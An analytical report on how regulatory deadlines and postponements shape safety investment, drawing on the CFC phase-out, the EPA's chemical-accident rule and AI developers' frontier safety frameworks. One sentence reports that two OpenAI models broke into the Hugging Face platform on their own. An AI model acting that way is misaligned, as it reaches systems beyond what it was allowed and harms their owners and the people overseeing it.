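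In September 1986, a year before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, DuPont published a statement supporting an international limit on CFC emissions. The company wrote that neither the market nor regulation had "provided the needed incentives" to bring most of the substitutes into use. It thought that with those incentives, companies could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, including time for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment.

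The forecast was close, since DuPont launched its first new refrigerants in 1991. If it had continued its research in 1981, it might have had products ready near the time of the Protocol. But the toxicity tests could have gone badly. In 1988 a promising solvent proved highly toxic to laboratory animals during a two-year test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont could not shorten such a test much by spending more, so it was hard for the company to catch up on work it had put off.

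### Cost, new science or profit

DuPont itself emphasised high costs as the explanation. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." According to Parson's history, manufacturers expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. This explains why DuPont would not sell them in an unregulated market, but not why it stopped its research around 1981 and resumed it in 1986. The substitutes were expensive throughout, but the chance that a rule would force customers to buy them changed.

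The science changed around the same time, which makes its effect harder to separate. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from well over 10% to 2–4%. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. According to AIP, Kevin Fay, who led the industry's lobby group, told a 1995 congressional hearing that taking part in a 1986 scientific assessment had changed the industry's view.

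The new findings probably did influence DuPont, but partly by making regulation more likely. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company's environmental manager and Fay both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont supported a limit even though it said in its statement that it saw no immediate danger from current emissions and expected the main scientific questions to remain open for years.

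DuPont also stood to profit from regulation. Its two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the loss of the spray-can market had left American producers with too much capacity. The substitutes were harder to make, so DuPont expected fewer competitors and higher margins. These substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the old gases, but only if governments created the market. DuPont therefore had a reason to support regulation, which Chrysler never did. An AI developer is usually in a position more like Chrysler's, since a duty to monitor its own models gives it nothing new to sell. Regulation is more likely to benefit companies that sell tests or audits to other firms, as it did DuPont.

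European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough before it changed its policy. Dugoua tested this idea using American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped once the Montreal Protocol was signed, but they rose gradually. Chemists had known of most of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were, how to produce them cheaply and how to adapt equipment to them.

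Dugoua estimated the Protocol's effect by comparing the 14 substitutes with other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes increased by about 400% from their levels before the Protocol, and articles by about 500%. A second method, which built a closer match from a weighted mixture of the other chemicals, gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The rise was about as large for substitutes not used in consumer appliances, so consumer pressure is unlikely to explain it.

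This is strong evidence that innovation followed the Protocol, but it can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the science, because the first firm evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole came within weeks of the signing. Patents also don't record preparation such as toxicity tests or factory plans. Dugoua found few patents on the substitutes before 1987, even in the 1970s when DuPont had a research programme. The prospect of regulation had apparently led companies to look for options, and the signed treaty led many more to pay for development.

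### A schedule that moved forward

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve it by 1998. Developing countries that used little could delay for ten years. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join and threatened to ban imports from them of products made with CFCs, so a producer could not easily escape the limits by moving abroad. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000. In 1992 the United States moved its deadline up to the end of 1995, and the treaty's members then agreed on almost the same date for all industrial countries.

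Each move to an earlier deadline benefited companies that had started early and left those that had waited for the original dates with less time to catch up. If DuPont had built a factory for substitutes to meet the 1998 target, the earlier deadlines would have brought it customers sooner. A postponement would have left the factory idle, much as the 1973 suspension made Honda's cleaner engine less valuable.

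DuPont at first wanted 20 to 30 years to phase out CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. But within days of new evidence in March 1988 that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. By 1991, with its substitutes on the way, it was encouraging the EPA to bring the deadline forward.

Producers could also earn more from CFCs while they developed substitutes. The EPA expected the five American producers to gain about $7 billion as limits on supply raised prices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. DuPont's CFC profits had already risen 50% from 1986 to 1987, and the company said most of the money would go into research on alternatives. In 1990 Congress taxed part of the gain.

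Dugoua argued that the modest first target forced companies to invest in replacing CFCs and that they learned to do it more cheaply, which allowed governments to agree to deeper cuts later. DuPont had less reason than the car makers to fear that its research would bring stricter rules, because stricter limits on CFCs enlarged the market for its substitutes.

Part of that market never developed. DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC business was selling a solvent that electronics companies used to clean circuit boards. Many of these companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for a DuPont substitute. "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace," one environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe. The published end date gave customers as well as producers a reason to invest, and some customers found cheaper ways to comply.

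Governments also tightened the rules on some substitutes. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which are similar to CFCs but do less damage to ozone. In 1990 it warned Congress that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment and might keep customers on CFCs for longer. Congress still set limits, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. Companies that adopted it to replace CFCs quickly would therefore have to pay to switch again.

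## The postponed US rule on preventing chemical accidents

The US programme for preventing chemical accidents requires work much closer to AI risk management than preparing registration files under REACH. Plants must analyse what could go wrong, investigate incidents and audit their own compliance, and inspectors have no numerical limit to check them against. Since January 2017 the EPA has expanded these duties, tried to suspend the expansion, lost in court, removed most of the new duties, restored many of them, and proposed to cut them again. The federal deadlines for two of the main additions, an analysis of safer technology and an outside audit after an accident, have still not arrived for any plant.

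### What the Risk Management Program asks of a plant

The Risk Management Program applies to any site that keeps more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in a process. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the program had 11,510 registered sites in 2023, including oil refineries, water treatment plants and cold-storage warehouses that use ammonia. Each site must work out the worst release it could cause, review its past accidents, coordinate with local emergency services and file a plan with the EPA.

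Sites where a release is unlikely to reach the public have few other duties. Refineries and chemical plants usually fall under the strictest of three levels. At that level, a team must identify how each process could fail and decide which safeguards would prevent or contain the failure. The plant must also control changes to its equipment, investigate incidents and audit its compliance every three years. Its own staff can do the audit, and the plant largely decides which safeguards are good enough, much as an AI developer does when it writes a safety framework.

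### The 2017 amendments and three delays

An explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, killed 15 people in April 2013, including twelve firefighters and other first responders, and caused $230 million of damage. These figures come from *Air Alliance Houston, et al v. EPA, et al* (2018), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on whether the EPA could delay its response. Safety+Health's *Appeals court strikes down EPA’s attempt to delay Chemical Disaster Rule* quotes two senators who used agency data to count more than 1,500 serious incidents and 58 deaths at chemical facilities from 2004 to 2013.

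The EPA published its amendments on 13 January 2017, a week before a new president took office. After an accident, a plant would have to look for the root cause and hire an outside auditor. Paper, petroleum and chemical plants would have to consider safer technology, such as a less dangerous substance, and record whether it was practicable. Plants had until March 2018 to improve coordination with local emergency services, and until March 2021 to do most of the more expensive work.

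The EPA had estimated that the proposed version of the rule would cost $131.2 million a year, or about $10,500 for each of 12,500 sites. It also estimated that releases caused $274.7 million a year in on-site damage, but could not say how much of this the rule would prevent. Companies bear much of the on-site damage, so they have some reason of their own to prevent accidents even without a rule.

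The new administration first delayed the rule by a week. In March 2017 it granted industry petitions to reconsider the rule and suspended it for three months. In June it postponed the rule's effective date, when the amendments as a whole would become law, by another 20 months to 19 February 2019. The 2021 deadlines formally remained the same, but the EPA said it might revise or rescind the rule in the meantime.

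### Why the court struck down the delay

Community groups, a steelworkers' union and eleven states challenged the 20-month delay. The EPA relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that lets it choose an effective date "assuring compliance as expeditiously as practicable". It argued that the issues were too complex to review in three months, and that plants should not have to spend money preparing for requirements that might soon change.

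The D.C. Circuit rejected this defence in August 2018. Under another section of the Act, reconsidering a rule does not postpone it, and the EPA may suspend a rule during reconsideration for at most three months. The court held that the EPA could not avoid this specific limit by using its general power to set dates. The EPA had not found that plants needed 20 more months to comply, but wanted the time for its own review. The court said it "makes a mockery of the statute" to delay a rule for this reason under a power meant to speed up compliance.

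The judges also found the delay arbitrary, because the EPA had not explained why it could not review the rule while the rule was in force. The agency had considered how long plants needed for each duty when it set the original dates, and it gave no good reason for abandoning those conclusions. The EPA pointed out that federal investigators had since attributed the West explosion to arson, but the court replied that the agency had cited many other accidents and that arson was no reason to delay duties meant to protect emergency crews.

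The court treated the time before a deadline as part of the protection, so an agency can cause harm by suspending a rule long before its main duties take effect. The EPA had argued that the delay would spare plants substantial compliance work but do the public little harm, because most of the major duties were not due until 2021 anyway. "EPA cannot have it both ways," the court wrote. The delay could spare plants work between 2017 and 2019 only if they would otherwise have been preparing then, and in that case it took away some of that preparation.

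The EPA's concern about wasted preparation made economic sense, since coal plants in Minnesota had saved money by waiting for a court ruling. But the court reviewing the postponement observed that the EPA itself had created the doubt about the rule's future, and held that such doubt did not justify delaying protections.

### What American agencies may still postpone

The court called its holding narrow. The EPA could still change the duties and their dates if it made a substantive decision and gave reasons that would stand up in court. The three-month limit applies to rules under the Clean Air Act, but the requirement to justify a delay applies to federal agencies more widely. The judges quoted another appeals court's ruling from that year that deciding to reconsider a rule does not by itself give an agency authority "to indefinitely delay the existing rule". These limits do not bind a legislature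 that changes a date in its own law, as Colorado's did with its AI act.

In October 2026, the EPA used its remaining freedom to postpone deadlines by moving a related one under the Clean Water Act. Some sites that could spill hazardous substances into rivers or lakes now have until June 2030, instead of June 2027, to prepare response plans. Waters (2026) reports in *Hazardous Spill Planning* that industry groups, utilities and local governments wanted more time, citing modelling, guidance and costs. The EPA estimated how much the delay would save, but the record contains no comparable estimate of the benefits lost over the three years.

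The 2018 ruling also came too late to restore much confidence in the accident rule. In August 2017 the court had refused to suspend the delay while it heard the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*, so the delay lasted 14 months before the court struck it down. During the delay, in May 2018, the EPA proposed to rescind or revise almost all the new requirements, as Akin Gump's *Stay or Go* reports. Industry groups, including the American Chemistry Council, had also sued to overturn the amendments, according to Earthjustice's *Opening Brief on Challenge to EPA's Delay of the Chemical Disaster Rule* (2017).

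After the ruling, a plant manager again faced a legal deadline of March 2021 but had good reason to expect a repeal before then. In the worked example, an expected repeal discourages early work far more than a short delay does. A legal limit on postponement therefore does little to encourage early investment if the agency can still remove the requirement.

### Removed, restored and in doubt again

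In December 2019 the EPA removed most of the new prevention duties, about 15 months before they were due. In March 2024, under another president, it restored many of them and expanded the requirements on safer technology. All refineries and chemical plants under the rule's strictest level would have to analyse their options for using it. They would also have to put at least one practicable measure in place, such as a blast wall, if they were within a mile of another such plant, had had a recent accident, or were refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid to make petrol.

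Most of these duties were due on 10 May 2027. In February 2026, again about 15 months before the deadline, the EPA proposed to remove or narrow many of them.

| Duty | Date in the 2017 rule | Date in the 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with local emergency services | 14 March 2018 | No new date | No new date |
| Find the root cause of an accident | 15 March 2021 | 10 May 2027 | Keep the 2027 date |
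| Outside audit after an accident | 15 March 2021 | 10 May 2027 | Remove, or require only after two accidents in five years |
| Analyse safer technology | 15 March 2021 | 10 May 2027 | New processes only, three years after the final rule |
| Put a safer measure in place | None | 10 May 2027 | Remove |
| Plan for employee participation | None | 10 May 2027 | Simplify; keep the 2027 date |
| Give hazard information to the public on request | 15 March 2021 | 10 May 2027 | EPA would publish it instead |

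Sources: D.C. Circuit; EPA. The 2019 rule removed the duties due in March 2021 that the table lists.

Under the narrower audit option, the duty would begin three years after the final rule and expire ten years later. The EPA would use those years to collect data on whether outside audits work.

Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of 2026 (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, August 2026). None had appeared by early December, so May 2027 remains the legal deadline for all the 2024 duties in the table. A plant has about five months left to do work that the EPA has proposed to stop requiring.

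The long preparation periods contributed to this problem. Plants need several years to analyse and rebuild complex processes, but three or four years also gives a new administration time to repeal the duty before plants have to comply. Both times, the most expensive duties came due after the next presidential inauguration. An earlier first deadline, such as one year for the analysis, with the physical changes due later, would have left less time for a repeal before any work was done.

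The EPA had changed its mind about whether to require outside audits and which plants should need them. It acknowledged that its "inconsistency has caused regulatory uncertainty" for plant owners, and blamed the inconsistency partly on a lack of data.

### What plants did in the meantime

No study appears to have measured how these reversals changed plants' safety spending. The EPA doesn't seem to know either, since in 2026 it asked plants whether they had already spent money on reading the 2024 rule, analysing safer technology or meeting other requirements. Its estimate of the savings still includes $39.7 million for becoming familiar with the rule, which was almost two years old by then. Any plant that had started to prepare would already have spent its share of that money, so the EPA seems to have assumed that most had not.

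Plants probably had the most reason to postpone putting safer measures in place. The EPA estimated that these measures would account for about two thirds of the 2024 rule's total cost of $256.9 million a year. Only 662 plants would have had to adopt them, at an average of about $255,000 each per year. Some would have paid far more, since replacing or modifying a hydrofluoric acid unit costs between $50 million and $900 million, and a refinery could hardly recover that money if the rule were repealed. Outside audits would have cost the whole industry at most about $7.5 million a year.

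Few plants needed to prepare for an audit, because only an accident would trigger one. The 81 reportable accidents in 2023 would have led to at most 81 audits, so auditing firms had little reason to train specialists, especially while the requirement kept changing. Companies had warned before the 2024 rule that qualified auditors would be hard to find, and the EPA later admitted that it had no data on whether there were enough. Yearly audits of AI developers would give auditors steadier work, but from far fewer clients.

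The duty to install safer measures may also have discouraged honest analysis. The EPA argued in 2026 that owners might avoid considering expensive options that they could then be forced to adopt. Car makers had a similar reason to hold back research in the 1970s. The incentive is real, although the EPA was arguing for repeal and offered no example of a plant that behaved this way.

Some companies reduced the hazard enough to leave the programme. By October 2016, 1,998 sites that had left reported that they no longer used any regulated substance, and 1,215 had cut their stocks below the threshold, according to figures that commenters gave the EPA. These sites left before the 2017 amendments, and nobody recorded how many did so to avoid the rules. The figures are therefore not evidence of how firms respond to a deadline, but they show that firms can reduce the hazard instead of building more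 safety capacity.

### What the accident figures can and cannot show

Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered sites also fell, but the accident rate still dropped by about 41%. The EPA took this as evidence that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. The expensive 2017 duties never came into force, so they can't have caused the decline directly. Some plants may have improved safety because they expected the duties to take effect, but the older rules, the plants' own interest in avoiding damage, or changes in production could also explain the decline.

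Campaigners used accident figures to argue the opposite. Earthjustice's *Community Groups Force EPA to End Delay of Chemical Disaster Rule* counts more than 58 major incidents during the delay. Earthjustice represented some of the groups that sued. Its count does not show how many incidents the rule would have prevented, and most of the new duties would not have applied until 2021 anyway. One incident on its list, a refinery accident in Wisconsin that forced an evacuation, occurred in April 2018, six weeks after the original deadline for plants to improve coordination with emergency services. The delay could have affected the response, but the count does not establish that it did.

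Local rules offer a better comparison, because they stayed in place while the federal ones changed. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California require some plants to consider safer technology. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and used this to justify repeal. In 2022 it concluded that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion. The later view is more convincing, because a state that averages ten accidents a decade could easily have seven or thirteen by chance, and that variation could hide the effect of a useful rule.

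Researchers could learn more from what plants spend than from how often they have accidents. They would need each plant's yearly spending on safety engineers, equipment and outside advice, and the dates it started and finished its analyses. They could then compare plants in New Jersey, where the state duty continued, with similar plants elsewhere before and after each federal reversal. If doubt about the federal rule delayed investment, spending should have fallen more outside New Jersey than inside it in 2017 and 2018, and again after the 2026 proposal.

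The 2024 rule's one-mile boundary allows another test. A chemical plant slightly less than a mile from its nearest neighbour would have to install a safer measure, while one slightly more than a mile away would usually only have to analyse its options. The EPA chose one mile because it was the median distance between such plants, so many plants should fall on each side. If the plants just inside the boundary increased their spending in 2024 and cut it after February 2026, the change in the rule would probably be the cause.

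Plants already file plans that give some dates, such as when they last reviewed their safety information, but they have to fully update these plans only every five years. The 2024 rule would also have required existing refineries and chemical plants to report the safer technology they had considered. Under the 2026 proposal, plants would have to report this only for new processes, so researchers would find it harder to learn how existing plants had responded.

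## What AI developers did before deadlines that held

Developers of the most capable AI models have already passed three deadlines that were not postponed, while US chemical plants have yet to reach the deadlines for their most expensive new safety duties. The AI deadlines were February 2025 for a voluntary promise, August 2025 for the EU's duties on general-purpose models, and January 2026 for California's SB 53. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer published a document by each date, but they know much less about its staff, tests and audits.

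### The Seoul promise

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, with details due before a summit in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. These promises were not legally binding.

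*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates the public versions of these frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also names the signatories that had not published a framework by late 2025.

| First framework published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
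| June and early July 2024 | Naver, Magic | 2 |
| 3–11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere | 6 |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Related documents only | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| None by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

Sources: Zhu; METR.

The deadline cannot have prompted the three frameworks that already existed. After Magic published in early July 2024, no other signatory published a first framework for seven months. Then six published theirs within nine days, around the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. The worked example predicts this delay when firms can write a document quickly, because they gain little by starting early. The deadline still seems to have mattered, since half of the frameworks appeared around that date even though firms faced no threat of a fine.

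Some companies published on time but did not keep the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly met every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, both of which had published something. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. xAI did not replace its draft with a final version until August.

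Companies that published no framework faced no formal penalty. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on public evidence and their survey answers.

### Europe's year of duties without fines

Developers faced no fines during the first year of the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission must wait two years to enforce the duties for models that were already on the market. A developer that worried only about fines could therefore treat August 2026, or August 2027 for an older model, as the real deadline.

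In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that explained how to comply. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed it by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing required little of companies at first, and the Commission offered signatories simpler compliance and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the code.

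Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Both still had to obey the law. Mistral signed, though it had missed the Seoul deadline. The code requires developers to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have a framework that outsiders cannot see.

Zhu's dates show no new or revised frameworks in the six weeks before the duties began. xAI published its final framework on 20 August 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its own on 22 September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation and misalignment in 2025. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks including harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement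 of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The law therefore probably influenced what developers wrote, though growing research on these risks may have too.

The extra year for older models gave developers a reason to launch before August 2025, much as truck buyers rushed to buy before a new standard took effect. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify. The extra year probably matters little to a developer that replaces its main model within about a year.

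In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers that had expected the AI Office to do nothing for months were wrong, because it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

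In the six weeks before fines became possible, xAI, Naver and Anthropic all revised their frameworks. Anthropic's revision is weak evidence that the deadline mattered, because the company published five new versions of its main policy between February and July 2026. xAI's revision of 30 June is more revealing. The previous version required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. xAI replaced that limit with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk. "Systemic risk" is the EU's legal term, so the revision brought the wording closer to the law, but it also removed a limit that outsiders could check.

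An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how much the first year had achieved. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If he was right, the AI Office still had no dependable way to hear about incidents after almost a year of legal duties.

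### What changed around California's deadline

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about three months before it took effect. Most large developers could prepare by adapting the frameworks they already had. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December, and xAI revised its framework on 30 December. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta entered 2026 with frameworks last substantially revised between February and September 2025.

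Zhu traced how individual commitments changed across twelve revisions. The table shows the revisions that five American companies made from December 2025, except Anthropic's smaller updates.

| Revision | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
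| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

A moved commitment survives only in another document or as a non-binding recommendation. Source: Zhu.

xAI's revision just before the deadline was small and mostly made its framework stricter. Meta's was by far the largest expansion, but it also replaced a commitment not to release high-risk models with one to release them only after sufficient safeguards. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It said that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code requires a review every twelve months, so in this case a legal minimum seems to have lowered a voluntary standard.

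Across all twelve revisions, which go back to 2024, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The share was 78% in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, so the law did not stop the weakening or clearly accelerate it. These figures exclude 173 new commitments, so a framework could become longer and cover more risks while its older commitments became weaker.

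SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Zhu found that developers' own accounts failed to fully identify 60% of material changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. A developer can explain in general terms why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. Zhu found no published explanation for xAI's June revision. The law does not define a material change, so this may not be a breach. The percentages are uncertain because Zhu relied heavily on language models to classify the changes and no second person independently checked the classifications.

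According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the law also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A vague framework makes this kind of defence easier.

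### Weaker promises to pause

Several developers had promised to stop development or release if a model became too dangerous. In February 2026, seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing depending on what competitors did. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments.

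Competition explains the change better than the fines for breaking a published promise do. Several of the new conditions refer to competition directly. The fines give a developer some reason to promise less, but the maximum of $1 million is only 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest yearly revenue at which they can apply. A pause of even a few weeks could cost a leading developer far more in lost sales. SB 53 could not prevent the change because it requires developers to publish and follow a framework but does not require the framework to include a pause.

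### Staff, tests and audits

The institute's survey gives some idea of how far companies had implemented their frameworks by spring 2026. OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, about two and a half years after publishing the first version. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and Google DeepMind said it had fully done so. Nobody verified these answers, and a company with an undemanding framework can implement it fully without much work.

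The survey also asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, while Z.ai answered "10+". Spending on safety is just as unclear. OpenAI told the institute that its non-profit foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, but that sum covers health as well as protection against AI risks and does not show what the company spends on testing its own models.

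Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had established programmes for testing dangerous capabilities and worked with outside testers. Meta had increased its internal and external testing. But two of the companies that answered said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing only after the model was in broad use inside the company. No developer had run trials to measure how much the models in the index helped people carry out dangerous tasks.

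xAI shows most clearly that a firm can meet a publication deadline without much visible safety capacity. It revised its framework two days before SB 53 took effect. Six months later, the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking the framework's thresholds to decisions about release. xAI had not answered the survey, so it may have had staff or procedures that the reviewers could not see.

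Only Meta's overall grade rose between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, from D to D+, while xAI's fell from D to F. Anthropic stayed at C+, the highest grade. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its panel and indicators changed slightly between editions, so small changes in the grades mean little. But a large increase in safety capacity around January 2026 would probably have affected them at least slightly.

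Developers show even less sign of preparing for the next deadlines. For a developer that already complies in California, the main new work is the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Anthropic had committed to some outside audits, but the reviewers found that almost no developer had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. They found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and recommended that Meta create a way to audit its framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Illinois's governor signed the law in July, so some developers may have started preparing since then.

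### Lawsuits, customers and the firms' own standards

Deadlines are only one possible reason for the safety work developers did. The three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit still had the three highest grades in 2026. Their own standards, size and public exposure may explain more of their lead than the legal deadlines do.

Lawsuits probably explain some of the new tests. By 2026, families had sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blamed on chatbots. OpenAI meanwhile added tests that simulate long conversations with users at risk of self-harm, and made them part of its standard checks before release. The frontier laws concern catastrophes, so they did not require these tests. OpenAI did not attribute the tests to the lawsuits, but a company has a financial reason to prevent harm that it may have to pay damages for. In the worked example, such lawsuits raise the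 private benefit b.

Governments can also act without a schedule. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing its new model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. A developer that fears a similar order has a reason to prepare even if its next legal deadline is years away.

All these pressures grew at about the same time as the new laws, and the same few companies faced most of them, so researchers have no comparison group like the coal plants that already faced secure state rules. The cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 is good evidence that a set date affects publication. No similar pattern is visible in staffing or testing.

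### How safety staff use an expected law

Research inside companies provides more direct evidence that an expected law can increase their capacity for safety work. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, mostly based on interviews, of people who work on AI in companies. They found that staff use both existing and expected regulation to win internal funding for work on fairness, transparency and safety. Staff describe this work as necessary for selling in a regulated market, which gives managers a reason to fund it that doesn't depend on the managers' personal ethics.

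Using regulation to argue for funding works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, because managers there are used to spending money on legal risks. Deng and colleagues cite eleven studies as evidence that staff use this argument. Staff also point to customer demand, the company's reputation, and tools that make the work cheaper. Deng and colleagues also report that the prospect of regulation has led companies to adopt internal policies and create specialised roles before any regulator could enforce a rule.

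Many of the studies describe teams that won some funding but remained severely understaffed and had to fit their checks into product schedules set by others. Some employees feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding money for safety work. An expected law can therefore lead a company to create a safety role without giving the person in it the time or authority to delay a launch.

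These findings may not apply fully to the companies covered by the frontier laws. Most of the studies covered older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The studies also relied largely on what employees said about their own work, and none of the figures in the review measures how much companies increased their budgets because of a law that had not yet taken effect.

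The review still helps explain why a deadline matters inside a company as well as to its owners. The worked example treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice a safety manager, like the risk teams at American banks, has to win resources from colleagues who may have doubts about the law. At any sign of a postponement, those who want the money for a product launch can argue that hiring safety staff should wait until next year.

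## What happened when AI deadlines moved

European firms had reason to doubt the AI Act's August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems almost two years in advance. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the harmonised standards, told the European Commission that they were significantly late, according to the Commission's renewed request for the standards. From then on, a safety manager who wanted money to prepare had to convince colleagues that the EU would enforce the duties even without the standards. In Colorado, legislators spent two years trying to rewrite the state's AI law. Both governments reached a decision only weeks before their deadlines, so firms didn't know the outcome when they had to decide whether to prepare.

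### Late standards and a last-minute amendment

Accounts differ on the extended deadline for the standards. Kroet and the European Parliament put it in August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) puts it in August 2026, the month the duties were to begin. That document, the standards committee's slides for national officials, projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. On either account, a firm that waited for the standards would have had almost no time to apply them.

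The committee explained that the standards were the first of their kind, that participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. If the vote was skipped, the committee would save any consultation comments for the next version. Firms that follow the first version may therefore have to revise their work fairly soon.

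A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the deadlines. In March 2026, the member states and the responsible committees of the Parliament backed a delay, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Sharma's *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May.

| Step | Date | Days left before the old deadline |
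|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 19 November 2025 | 256 |
| Member states agree their position | 13 March 2026 | 142 |
| Parliament's committees agree theirs | 18 March 2026 | 137 |
| Provisional agreement | 7 May 2026 | 87 |
| Parliament adopts the regulation | 16 June 2026 | 47 |
| Council adopts the regulation | 29 June 2026 | 34 |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 | 9 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 6 |

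Sources: European Union; Niestadt; Sharma. The Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the table follows the Official Journal.

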